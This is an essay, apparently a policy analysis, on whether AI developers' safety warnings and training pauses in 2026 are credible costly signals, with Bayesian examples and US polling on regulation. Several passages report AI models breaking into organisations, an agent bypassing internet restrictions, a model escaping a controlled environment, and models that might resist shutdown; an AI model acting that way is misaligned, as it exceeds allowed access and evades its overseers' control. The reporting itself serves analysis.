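Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, a passenger has no reason to lie when warning the driver about a flooded road. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such talk conveys less as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international politics, points out that bad outcomes, including war, can follow when nobody can send a credible signal.

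A costly signal is one way out, but the expense alone proves little. Suppose that being believed is worth b to any company and that an act costs c. A company that really fears the danger also values the act for its own sake, at v, perhaps because it wants more time for testing. Only a sincere company will act if

b < c < b + v

If the act costs 100 and being believed is worth 70, an insincere company would lose 30 by acting. A sincere company would gain a further 50 (v) from the act, leaving it 20 ahead. If being believed is worth 120, both companies would gain by acting, so observers could no longer use the act to tell them apart.

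CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published in October 2023, applies this theory to AI. CSET counts a statement as a costly signal if the sender would pay a political, reputational or financial price for backing down. It describes four kinds of cost:

- Tying hands: making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test models.
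- Sunk costs: paying at the outset, for example for large testing facilities.
- Installment costs: accepting a price that falls due later, such as the cost of continuing verification.
- Reducible costs: paying now for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models that people can interpret.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a risk is serious once someone has warned about it:

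P(serious | warning) = P(warning | serious) × P(serious) / P(warning)

Suppose a listener believes the risk is serious with probability 0.3. A disinterested expert would warn with probability 0.8 if it is serious and 0.2 if it is not. The overall probability of a warning is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, so hearing one raises the listener's belief to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. The table repeats the calculation for a company that would profit from the resulting rule and for one that would lose by it. The probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real developers.

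| Speaker | Warns if serious | Warns if not serious | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Company that profits from the rule | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Company that loses by the rule | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

A company's warning about a danger is strongest as evidence when the company would lose from the regulation that might follow. Such a company often keeps quiet about a real danger but hardly ever invents one. A company that would profit from the regulation would probably have warned even if the danger weren't real, so its warning is very weak evidence. Someone who discovers that a company had a selfish motive should go back to roughly what they believed before the warning, not conclude that the danger is imaginary.

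A company's silence about risks is also weak evidence of safety if regulation would hurt the company. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, but Google didn't disclose this until September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

A listener may not know whether a company would gain or lose from a rule, since that depends on the rule's details. If both seem equally likely, a warning raises the listener's belief to 0.41. Agreement between companies with the same interest adds little. A second warning from a company that profits raises the belief only from 0.33 to 0.35, even if the two companies have not consulted each other. If a disinterested expert examines the evidence and also warns, the belief rises to 0.66.

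### Experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest

Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way. In an early study, *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had participants read an argument that courts and prosecutors should have either more power or less. Some participants believed the speaker was a successful prosecutor, and others believed he was a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

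In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had participants read a political speech that sided with the environment against a company accused of polluting a river. Beforehand, some learned whether the speaker's background favoured business or the environment, and others learned which side his audience favoured. Participants found the speech more persuasive and the speaker less biased when this information had led them to expect the opposite view. A speaker who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear seemed less sincere. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken explained that when people cannot attribute a speaker's position to his background or audience, they are more likely to attribute it to the facts.

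The experiments measured persuasion, so they cannot show that a surprising speaker is more often right. Each speaker also had one obvious interest, whereas a frontier developer may lose money from a rule and gain customers by asking for it. A company that knows about the effect can exploit it by making a small public concession while privately protecting its larger interests.

### "Decoding Intentions" and the quarrel at OpenAI

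*Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, compares a signal from OpenAI with one from Anthropic. Toner also sat on the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI.

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, a long document about the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers found it useful, but "Decoding Intentions" argues that it failed as a broader signal of commitment to safety because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. ChatGPT's success made competitors hurry, and Google set up a "green lane" to speed up internal product reviews. The signal was further weakened by complaints about copyright and data annotators' working conditions, and by how easily users got around GPT-4's safety controls.

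Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted the lost revenue as an installment cost and concluded that the delay had made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. Amodei later said the decision had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Nobody can know how well an earlier Claude would have sold, and outsiders had only Anthropic's word that it had been ready. Still, Anthropic gave up an opportunity, while OpenAI gave up very little by publishing a system card.

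Altman objected to the report. According to BNN Bloomberg (2023), he worried that criticism from a board member would look bad while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI, since regulators might suspect deeper problems. He wrote in an email quoted by the New York Times that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". His claim is what one would expect from the experiments, because people do not expect a director to criticise her own organisation. Toner defended the report as academic work and offered to answer the other directors' questions.

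Altman also tried to have Toner removed from the board. She said in May 2024 that he had lied to other directors to do so (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a similar account from the New Yorker, based on an unnamed source. The writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), thought the report was a pretext for removing her. Without Toner, Altman would have had a temporary majority and could have appointed friendly directors.

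The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The quarrel over the report was only part of the reason. Toner says the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal, after he had withheld information from them for years. Altman returned within five days, and Toner resigned.

### What the companies' own acts cost them

A developer that warns of danger but changes nothing about its own work has only talked. The table lists five occasions on which OpenAI or Anthropic either held back or decided not to promise that it would.

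| Act | Cost to the company | What outsiders could check | Released in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages, 2019 | Little revenue | Release dates, but not the full model at first | Smaller versions |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Some credibility | The wording of the policy | Claude Opus 4.6, the same month |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Weeks of work on its best models | Little beyond OpenAI's statements | GPT-6 Astra, from September 3 |
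| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Sales of a nearly finished model | That the planned release did not happen | GPT-6 Astra, already available |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | At least six weeks of its lead | A statement to investors | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9 |

#### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released progressively larger versions over the following months, and the full model in November. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* attributes the strategy to OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark. Amodei, then also at OpenAI, led the research team that built the model.

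OpenAI had no commercial product when it staged the release of GPT-2, so it gave up little by waiting. Outsiders could not test the full model until August, when two computer scientists published their own version, which they had trained for about $50,000. When OpenAI released its own full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That may be because GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or because the delay gave people time to prepare. Either way, the precaution revealed little about what OpenAI would do with a valuable product.

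#### The pause pledge

In 2023, Anthropic tried to bind itself by promising to stop training if its safety measures fell behind. While the promise was in force, the company briefly delayed one model. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He ordered more tests, although competitors were about to release models and Anthropic was completing a large funding round. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay "painful".

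Three months later Anthropic loosened its security standard for more dangerous models shortly before the standard took effect. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noticed that the change came about a week before Anthropic announced that it met the standard. The new version no longer required protecting a model's weights from theft by employees with any access to the systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was not sure it was, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access.

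In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under the new policy, a company in the lead delays its work until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses that lead. The exception makes sense if a careful company that stops alone just lets less careful ones overtake it. But competitors have been close behind Anthropic for most of its history, so the new promise applies mainly when it is easiest to keep.

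A public promise works as a signal only if breaking it would seriously hurt the company. When Anthropic changed its pledge, it drew some criticism, but its revenue kept growing. Announcing the change was more honest than keeping the pledge on paper and ignoring it. But legislators now have less reason to rely on any developer's promise about what it will do when stopping becomes expensive.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by June Anthropic was saying the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments should make the rules, not private companies acting alone, and neither company gave anything up by making its statement.

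#### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company imposed a two-week pause on part of its reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. In late September, after another agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns about the model.

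Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger signal than the pauses, because OpenAI had already paid for most of the work and gave up the sales. The pauses are harder to assess. METR and another research group, Redwood, published reports on the Hugging Face attack, but the dates and extent of the pauses come from OpenAI. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems also has reasons to stop that have little to do with whether it believes its own warnings, including lawsuits and attention from Congress. Anthropic's summer pauses also followed break-ins by its models. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios added that neither company was stopping altogether.

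Some of that year's delays were not the companies' choice. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also attributes the limited release of GPT-5.6 to a government request. These delays were expensive, but they are not evidence of what either company would have done on its own.

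Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the voluntary changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

#### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his essay of November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the passage. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied in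 January.

According to Mynavi News, it also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while small-scale research continued. These transfers make the delay more believable, because faking one this way would take many technical staff away from other work.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham.

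The best evidence for the delay is Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, where a false statement can have serious legal consequences. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the company told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The motive is less certain, because press accounts of the filing mention only protecting weights and intellectual property from theft, which any company would want, whereas the essay also mentions alignment.

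The delay's cost is also uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the essay caused the rise, shareholders gained more from the company being believed than they lost from the delay, and an insincere company might have done the same. But a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced index funds to buy its shares, so the rise cannot be attributed to the essay alone. Investors had also known about the delay since October, when Anthropic presented it as a risk to revenue.

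In another respect, Anthropic loses more from the delay than it would have a year earlier. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks at the old pace. The loss will hurt Anthropic only if its next model is late and a competitor's is not.

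Outsiders know even less about Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait before a new model works on its successor. The company decides which work is exempt as safety research, and Tech Trenches found no sign that anyone checks the wait or publishes a log. Embedded evaluators could do so, but according to thezvi, developers still withhold some access to protect their intellectual property.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

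Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it was too dangerous for general release. During tests the model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web, and an early version had escaped from a controlled environment and emailed the supervising researcher about it. Anthropic gave access to about 50 vetted partners so they could fix their software first.

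Critics called this marketing. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also implies that it is very powerful, and a short list of approved users makes access more desirable. The precedent they cite most often is GPT-2. They also noted that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos on the day of the announcement. That is embarrassing for a company guarding something it considers dangerous, although it could reflect poor security rather than insincerity.

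In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and resisted the government's restrictions on it. Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that this seemed to support the cynics, who could ask why Anthropic would release Fable if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. He nevertheless found Anthropic's actions understandable. He also thought that arguing Mythos was too weak to justify government action missed the point, because a later model would be strong enough.

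Anthropic's defenders can point to lost sales. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is a much larger sacrifice than OpenAI made over GPT-2, though the estimate is his own. *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page system card for a model it was not going to release. Anthropic's partners could also check the vulnerabilities in their own software.

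Independent tests support the claim that Mythos was unusually capable. In April, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. In May, METR estimated that Mythos could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, the most its tests could reliably measure.

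By September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all admitted that their models had broken into real organisations. Most of these cases involved models from developers other than Anthropic, so the cases confirm the general warning about cyberattacks more than Anthropic's specific claims about Mythos. But GPT-2 is now a poor comparison, because nobody found comparable harm in the months after its release.

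A company can describe a real danger and still have a marketing motive for doing so. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly appeared close to product launches or financing events, but admits it cannot prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic launched products so often that year that a warning on almost any date would have been close to a launch.

The content of a warning is more informative than its date. A company's admission that its safeguards have got worse is better evidence than its claim that a model is dangerously good at hacking, because the claim also makes the company look good. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking malicious instructions hidden in text, and that the model handled self-harm risk less well. Anthropic had reported both problems,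 but without emphasis and under a reassuring headline. The CAISS researchers found comparable regressions in the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Anthropic was also less alarming when it addressed investors. Mowshowitz read its stock-market filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. CBS News still found warnings there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist being shut down. If the company had used fear mainly to sell its shares, it would have had little reason to tone down its warnings for investors.

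## How the public has received the companies' calls for regulation

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down and meet independent safety standards, roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for. Most had wanted caution for more than a year before the companies called for a slowdown, and there is little sign in the polls that the calls changed many minds. Most Americans also distrusted the people who run AI companies.

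### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters surveyed Americans repeatedly in the weeks after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news of the companies' calls for slower development and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Other pollsters asked about AI more generally. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found more pessimism than optimism, and most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails.

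About 8 in 10 adults thought it very or extremely important for government to keep AI under human control, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Los Angeles Times carried the Associated Press's account of the poll as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. On December 4, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reported a November survey on trust in the industry's leaders.

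The table gives the main results. Quotation marks show a pollster's own words.

| Dates, 2026 | Pollster | Sample (margin of error) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 16–18 | CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 adults (±2.5) | What should happen to AI development? | Most would slow it but not stop it |
| Sept. 17–20 | Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults (±3) | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
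| Sept. 24–27 | Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults (±3.5) | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
| Sept. 30–Oct. 5 | Reuters/Ipsos | 3,526 registered voters (±2) | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | Yes 62% |
| Before Nov. 3 | AP-NORC | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | "Too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |
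| October | ABC/Post/Ipsos | US adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | Good 42%, bad 57% |
| Nov. 16–23 | Pew | 1,754 adults (±2.6) | How confident are you that tech company leaders will act in the public's best interests? | A great deal 4%, a fair amount 29%, little 45%, none 22% |

### Wanting a slowdown and distrusting the companies

The 55% who welcomed a slowdown and the 74% who had little or no trust in AI leaders come from different polls, so they do not show how many people held both views. Quinnipiac asked the same people about both subjects. It offered four options for the pace of AI development. Stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety attracted 30%, and slowing down attracted another 47%. If 77% want one or the other and 74% distrust the leaders, the share who hold both views must be at least

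77 + 74 − 100 = 51%

So at least about half of Americans want AI development to slow down or stop and also distrust the leaders of the companies, some of whom were themselves calling for a slowdown. By the same calculation, at least 60% distrust the leaders and would require companies to meet independent safety standards. Overall, 86% supported that requirement, even if the standards slowed development.

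These two opinions are consistent, since someone who expects AI companies to put profit first has a good reason to want an outsider to check them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how such AI develops. Respondents ranked the companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists. A company that asks for regulation in general can therefore win agreement from people who don't trust it.

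Distrust matters more when a company proposes a specific law. Most voters would have to rely on someone else's account to judge whether a court or an agency should be able to stop a model, or whether an evaluator is independent. The general questions in these polls don't show how people would react to such details. The polls also don't cover Amodei's compulsory waiting period, because he proposed it a week after the last one ended.

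People who want a slowdown also have different reasons from Amodei's. The non-profit Just Capital (2026) asked Americans who supported a pause what they most wanted companies to address during it. Data privacy and security came first with 21%, and 20% named AI safety, including the risk of losing control. Another 23% named no specific concern. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. That is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which warnings of catastrophe left people just as worried about immediate harms.

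Competition with other countries reduces support for a slowdown less than opponents of a slowdown might expect. Just Capital found that 40% of Americans thought losing technological or military dominance would be a major problem if AI development paused. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation, while 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, and notes that these answers left their priorities unclear. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was.

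### What people distrust

Pollsters usually measure trust in AI leaders in general terms. On November 13, YouGov (2026) asked, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" Pew asked whether technology leaders would act in the public's best interests. A person could give a low rating on either question and still believe Amodei when he says that AI is dangerous, because people should discount a speaker's claims least when he says something that hurts his own business. To find out, a pollster would have to ask whether people believe a particular warning.

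There is some evidence that an executive's views on regulation make little difference to how much young people trust him. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology leaders they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* that 71% did not trust Zuckerberg, 70% did not trust Musk and 69% did not trust Altman. The figures are nearly identical, although Zuckerberg has mostly opposed new rules and the other two have at times supported them. However, many respondents may not have known these positions, and some surely had other reasons to dislike the three men. The survey also came before the September calls for a slowdown.

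Americans do not trust the government that would write and enforce the rules much more than they trust the companies. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports that 32% had confidence in elected officials in Pew's November survey, compared with 33% for technology leaders, 38% for business leaders in general and 75% for the military. An earlier Pew survey, summarised in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*, found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it. People may therefore support regulation more because they worry about unregulated AI than because they trust the regulator.

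### Whether the calls changed minds

Americans already favoured caution on AI. In May 2025, 77% of respondents in the Axios Harris poll wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). That December, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to a rapid advance. Three days before Amodei's essay, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress found that more than two-thirds of voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams.

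The share of people who think AI is moving too fast doesn't seem to have risen either. It was 63% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64% in the AP-NORC poll. The two results aren't strictly comparable because Pew recorded 16% as not sure. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75% said "too quickly", which makes an increase since February look even less likely.

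The best test is a question the same pollster has repeated. CNA compares two Reuters/Ipsos results from October 2026 with those from August 2025, and the table adds similar comparisons from other polls.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About the same, Aug. 2025 | 62%, Oct. 2026 |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, Aug. 2026 | 39%, Sept. 2026 |
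| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | Little different, March 2026 | 53%, Sept. 2026 |
| Unfavourable view of AI (Navigator) | 51%, Sept. 2026 | 45%, Oct. 2026 |
| Would oppose a data centre in their community (Quinnipiac) | 65%, March 2026 | 72%, Sept. 2026 |
| Government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49%, Aug. 2025 | 57%, Oct. 2026 |

Opinion moved most on data centres and military targeting, which were not the subject of the companies' calls for a slowdown. The share of people who saw AI as having a negative effect on society rose by three points, which is no more than the poll's margin of error. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), by the progressive group Navigator Research, found that 46% viewed AI favourably in early October, up from 42% in its survey a month before, and that people were hearing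 both good and bad news about it.

The public's reaction to the companies' statements is very hard to separate from its reaction to the other events of the summer. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models before the end of August. In September a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules and Amodei's essay came within days of these warnings. A poll respondent who said on September 20 that AI needed to slow down could have been reacting to any of these events or to none of them.

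This problem is less serious because the fear for humankind did not change. The incidents, the resignation and the companies' warnings should all have made people more afraid. If the share of frightened voters stayed roughly the same over 14 months, then probably none of these events had a large and lasting effect, unless something else reassured people at the same time. President Trump's dismissal of the danger or ordinary experience of using chatbots may have done so. The strength of the fear could also have changed without affecting the percentage, because a voter who went from slightly worried to very worried would give the same answer.

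Pollsters could learn more from the 31% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who had not followed the companies' calls, but comparing them with the other 69% would not be enough, because people who follow AI news probably differed from the rest before the calls. Researchers would need to survey the same people before and after a major announcement, and ask both what they think about the issue and how much it matters to them.

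### Trust in companies and support for regulation

The 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey helps to explain why distrust of AI companies and support for regulation go together. It asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about trust, risk and regulation. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock et al., 2025) analysed the answers and found that people who saw greater risks from AI, and people who trusted the government more, were more likely to support measures such as slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support these measures.

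These are correlations, so they can't show that losing trust in companies makes people want regulation. A general suspicion of technology could cause both. But they suggest that a company's call for regulation might mainly affect people who trust the company, since they are less keen on rules and more likely to listen. People who distrust it mostly want rules already, and the company is unlikely to change their minds. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had at least some trust in AI leaders, so even a strong effect among those who do would hardly change the results of a national poll.

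The connection with trust in government may have changed since 2023, when a Democrat was president. In Pew's February 2026 survey, more Democrats than Republicans doubted the government's ability to regulate AI, yet in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, Democrats were more likely to want stricter rules. A Democrat may want Congress to pass a strong law and still not trust the Trump administration to enforce it. Voters with that distrust may also share Anthropic's fear that a president could abuse emergency powers, even if they want tougher regulation than its leaked bill proposed.

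### Party differences

Majorities of both parties support AI regulation, but the gap between the parties looks wider in October 2026 than it did earlier. The table's 2025 result comes from a digest of polls by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), its May result from YouGov (2026), and its mid-September figures from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters.

| Date | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
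|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Government should keep AI safety rules even if development slows (Gallup) | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Sept. 15–16, 2026 | Safety is a higher priority than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Sept. 30–Oct. 5, 2026 | Government should regulate AI more strictly (Reuters/Ipsos) | 80% | 61% | 19 |
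| October 2026 | AI is bad for society (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| Before Nov. 3, 2026 | AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

Part of the difference must come from the questions. Many Republicans dislike the phrase "stricter government regulation" whatever the industry, while hardly anybody opposes safety. The YouGov and AP-NORC questions about speed are the most comparable, and between those two polls the gap grew from 5 points to about 25. Most of that change was among Republicans. But two pollsters with different methods can disagree by several points, so the true increase could be much smaller.

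Company advocacy does not appear to have made AI safety partisan. The advocacy has grown since Altman asked for licences in 2023, with Anthropic supporting state laws in 2025 and beginning to fund Public First in February 2026. But the parties still differed by only a few points in mid-September 2026, days after Amodei's essay. At about the same time, CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow age or party.

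Trump is a more likely cause of any later change. He rejected calls for guardrails in mid-September and, according to The Pulse of NH, has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Republican voters who trust him may have adopted his view. The companies could have contributed indirectly, because their calls for a slowdown gave Trump something to oppose. However, he had supported rapid AI development since his return to office, so he would probably have opposed strict rules anyway.

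Trump's influence also has limits. In the *Trump and AI* survey, only 40% of Republicans approved of his AI policy, while 77% approved of his performance as president. Another 42% of Republicans were unsure about the policy. In October, 61% of Republicans still wanted stricter regulation. Neither party has an obvious advantage on the issue. About 4 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle it better.

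Repeating the same survey questions would provide better evidence. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, conducted in February and March 2026 and in June and July, with results by party. Both came before the September calls. A third survey with the same questions would show whether Republicans and Democrats have moved apart since then, but it couldn't by itself show whether Trump, the companies or the election campaign was responsible.

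### Opinion outside the United States

People in Britain have a similarly low opinion of the industry and want the government to have real power over AI. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that about three in five were not fans of the AI giants. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In the same survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. That increase came before the American companies called for a slowdown, so their calls cannot have caused it.

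People in other countries are more optimistic about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which combines surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that majorities in most of them think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, though people are becoming more nervous. People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

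People can be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They found that 70% thought AI regulation was necessary and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. Such widespread support is hard to attribute to statements by a few American executives, whom many respondents have probably never heard of.

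### The missing experiment

Polls can show that people want regulation and distrust the companies, but not whether knowing that a company wants a particular rule would change their support for it. No published experiment seems to have tested this by keeping a rule the same and varying whether an AI developer endorses it.

The closest evidence comes from a 1988 vote in California on five competing ballot measures to reform car insurance, most of them long and complicated. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters and found, in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), that those who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed voters. They used the industry's position as a clue to what a measure would do. If Americans treat AI companies the same way, Anthropic's support for a bill could lead a voter worried about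 AI to conclude that the bill is weak. But AI companies' positions are harder to interpret, because developers disagree with one another and one of them has asked for rules that would cost it money.

An experiment could settle the question by giving randomly chosen groups the same short description of a bill and varying only what they are told about its supporters. The bill might, for example, require independent testing and let a regulator block a dangerous model.

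| Group | What participants read about the bill's supporters | What the comparison with the first group shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The starting level of support |
| 2 | A leading AI company supports it | The effect of a company's endorsement |
| 3 | A leading AI company supports it, although it would delay the company's own products | Whether a visible cost makes the endorsement more persuasive |
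| 4 | A leading AI company supports it, and it would burden the company's competitors more | Whether a visible advantage makes it less persuasive |
| 5 | Independent scientists support it | The effect of an endorsement from a more trusted source |

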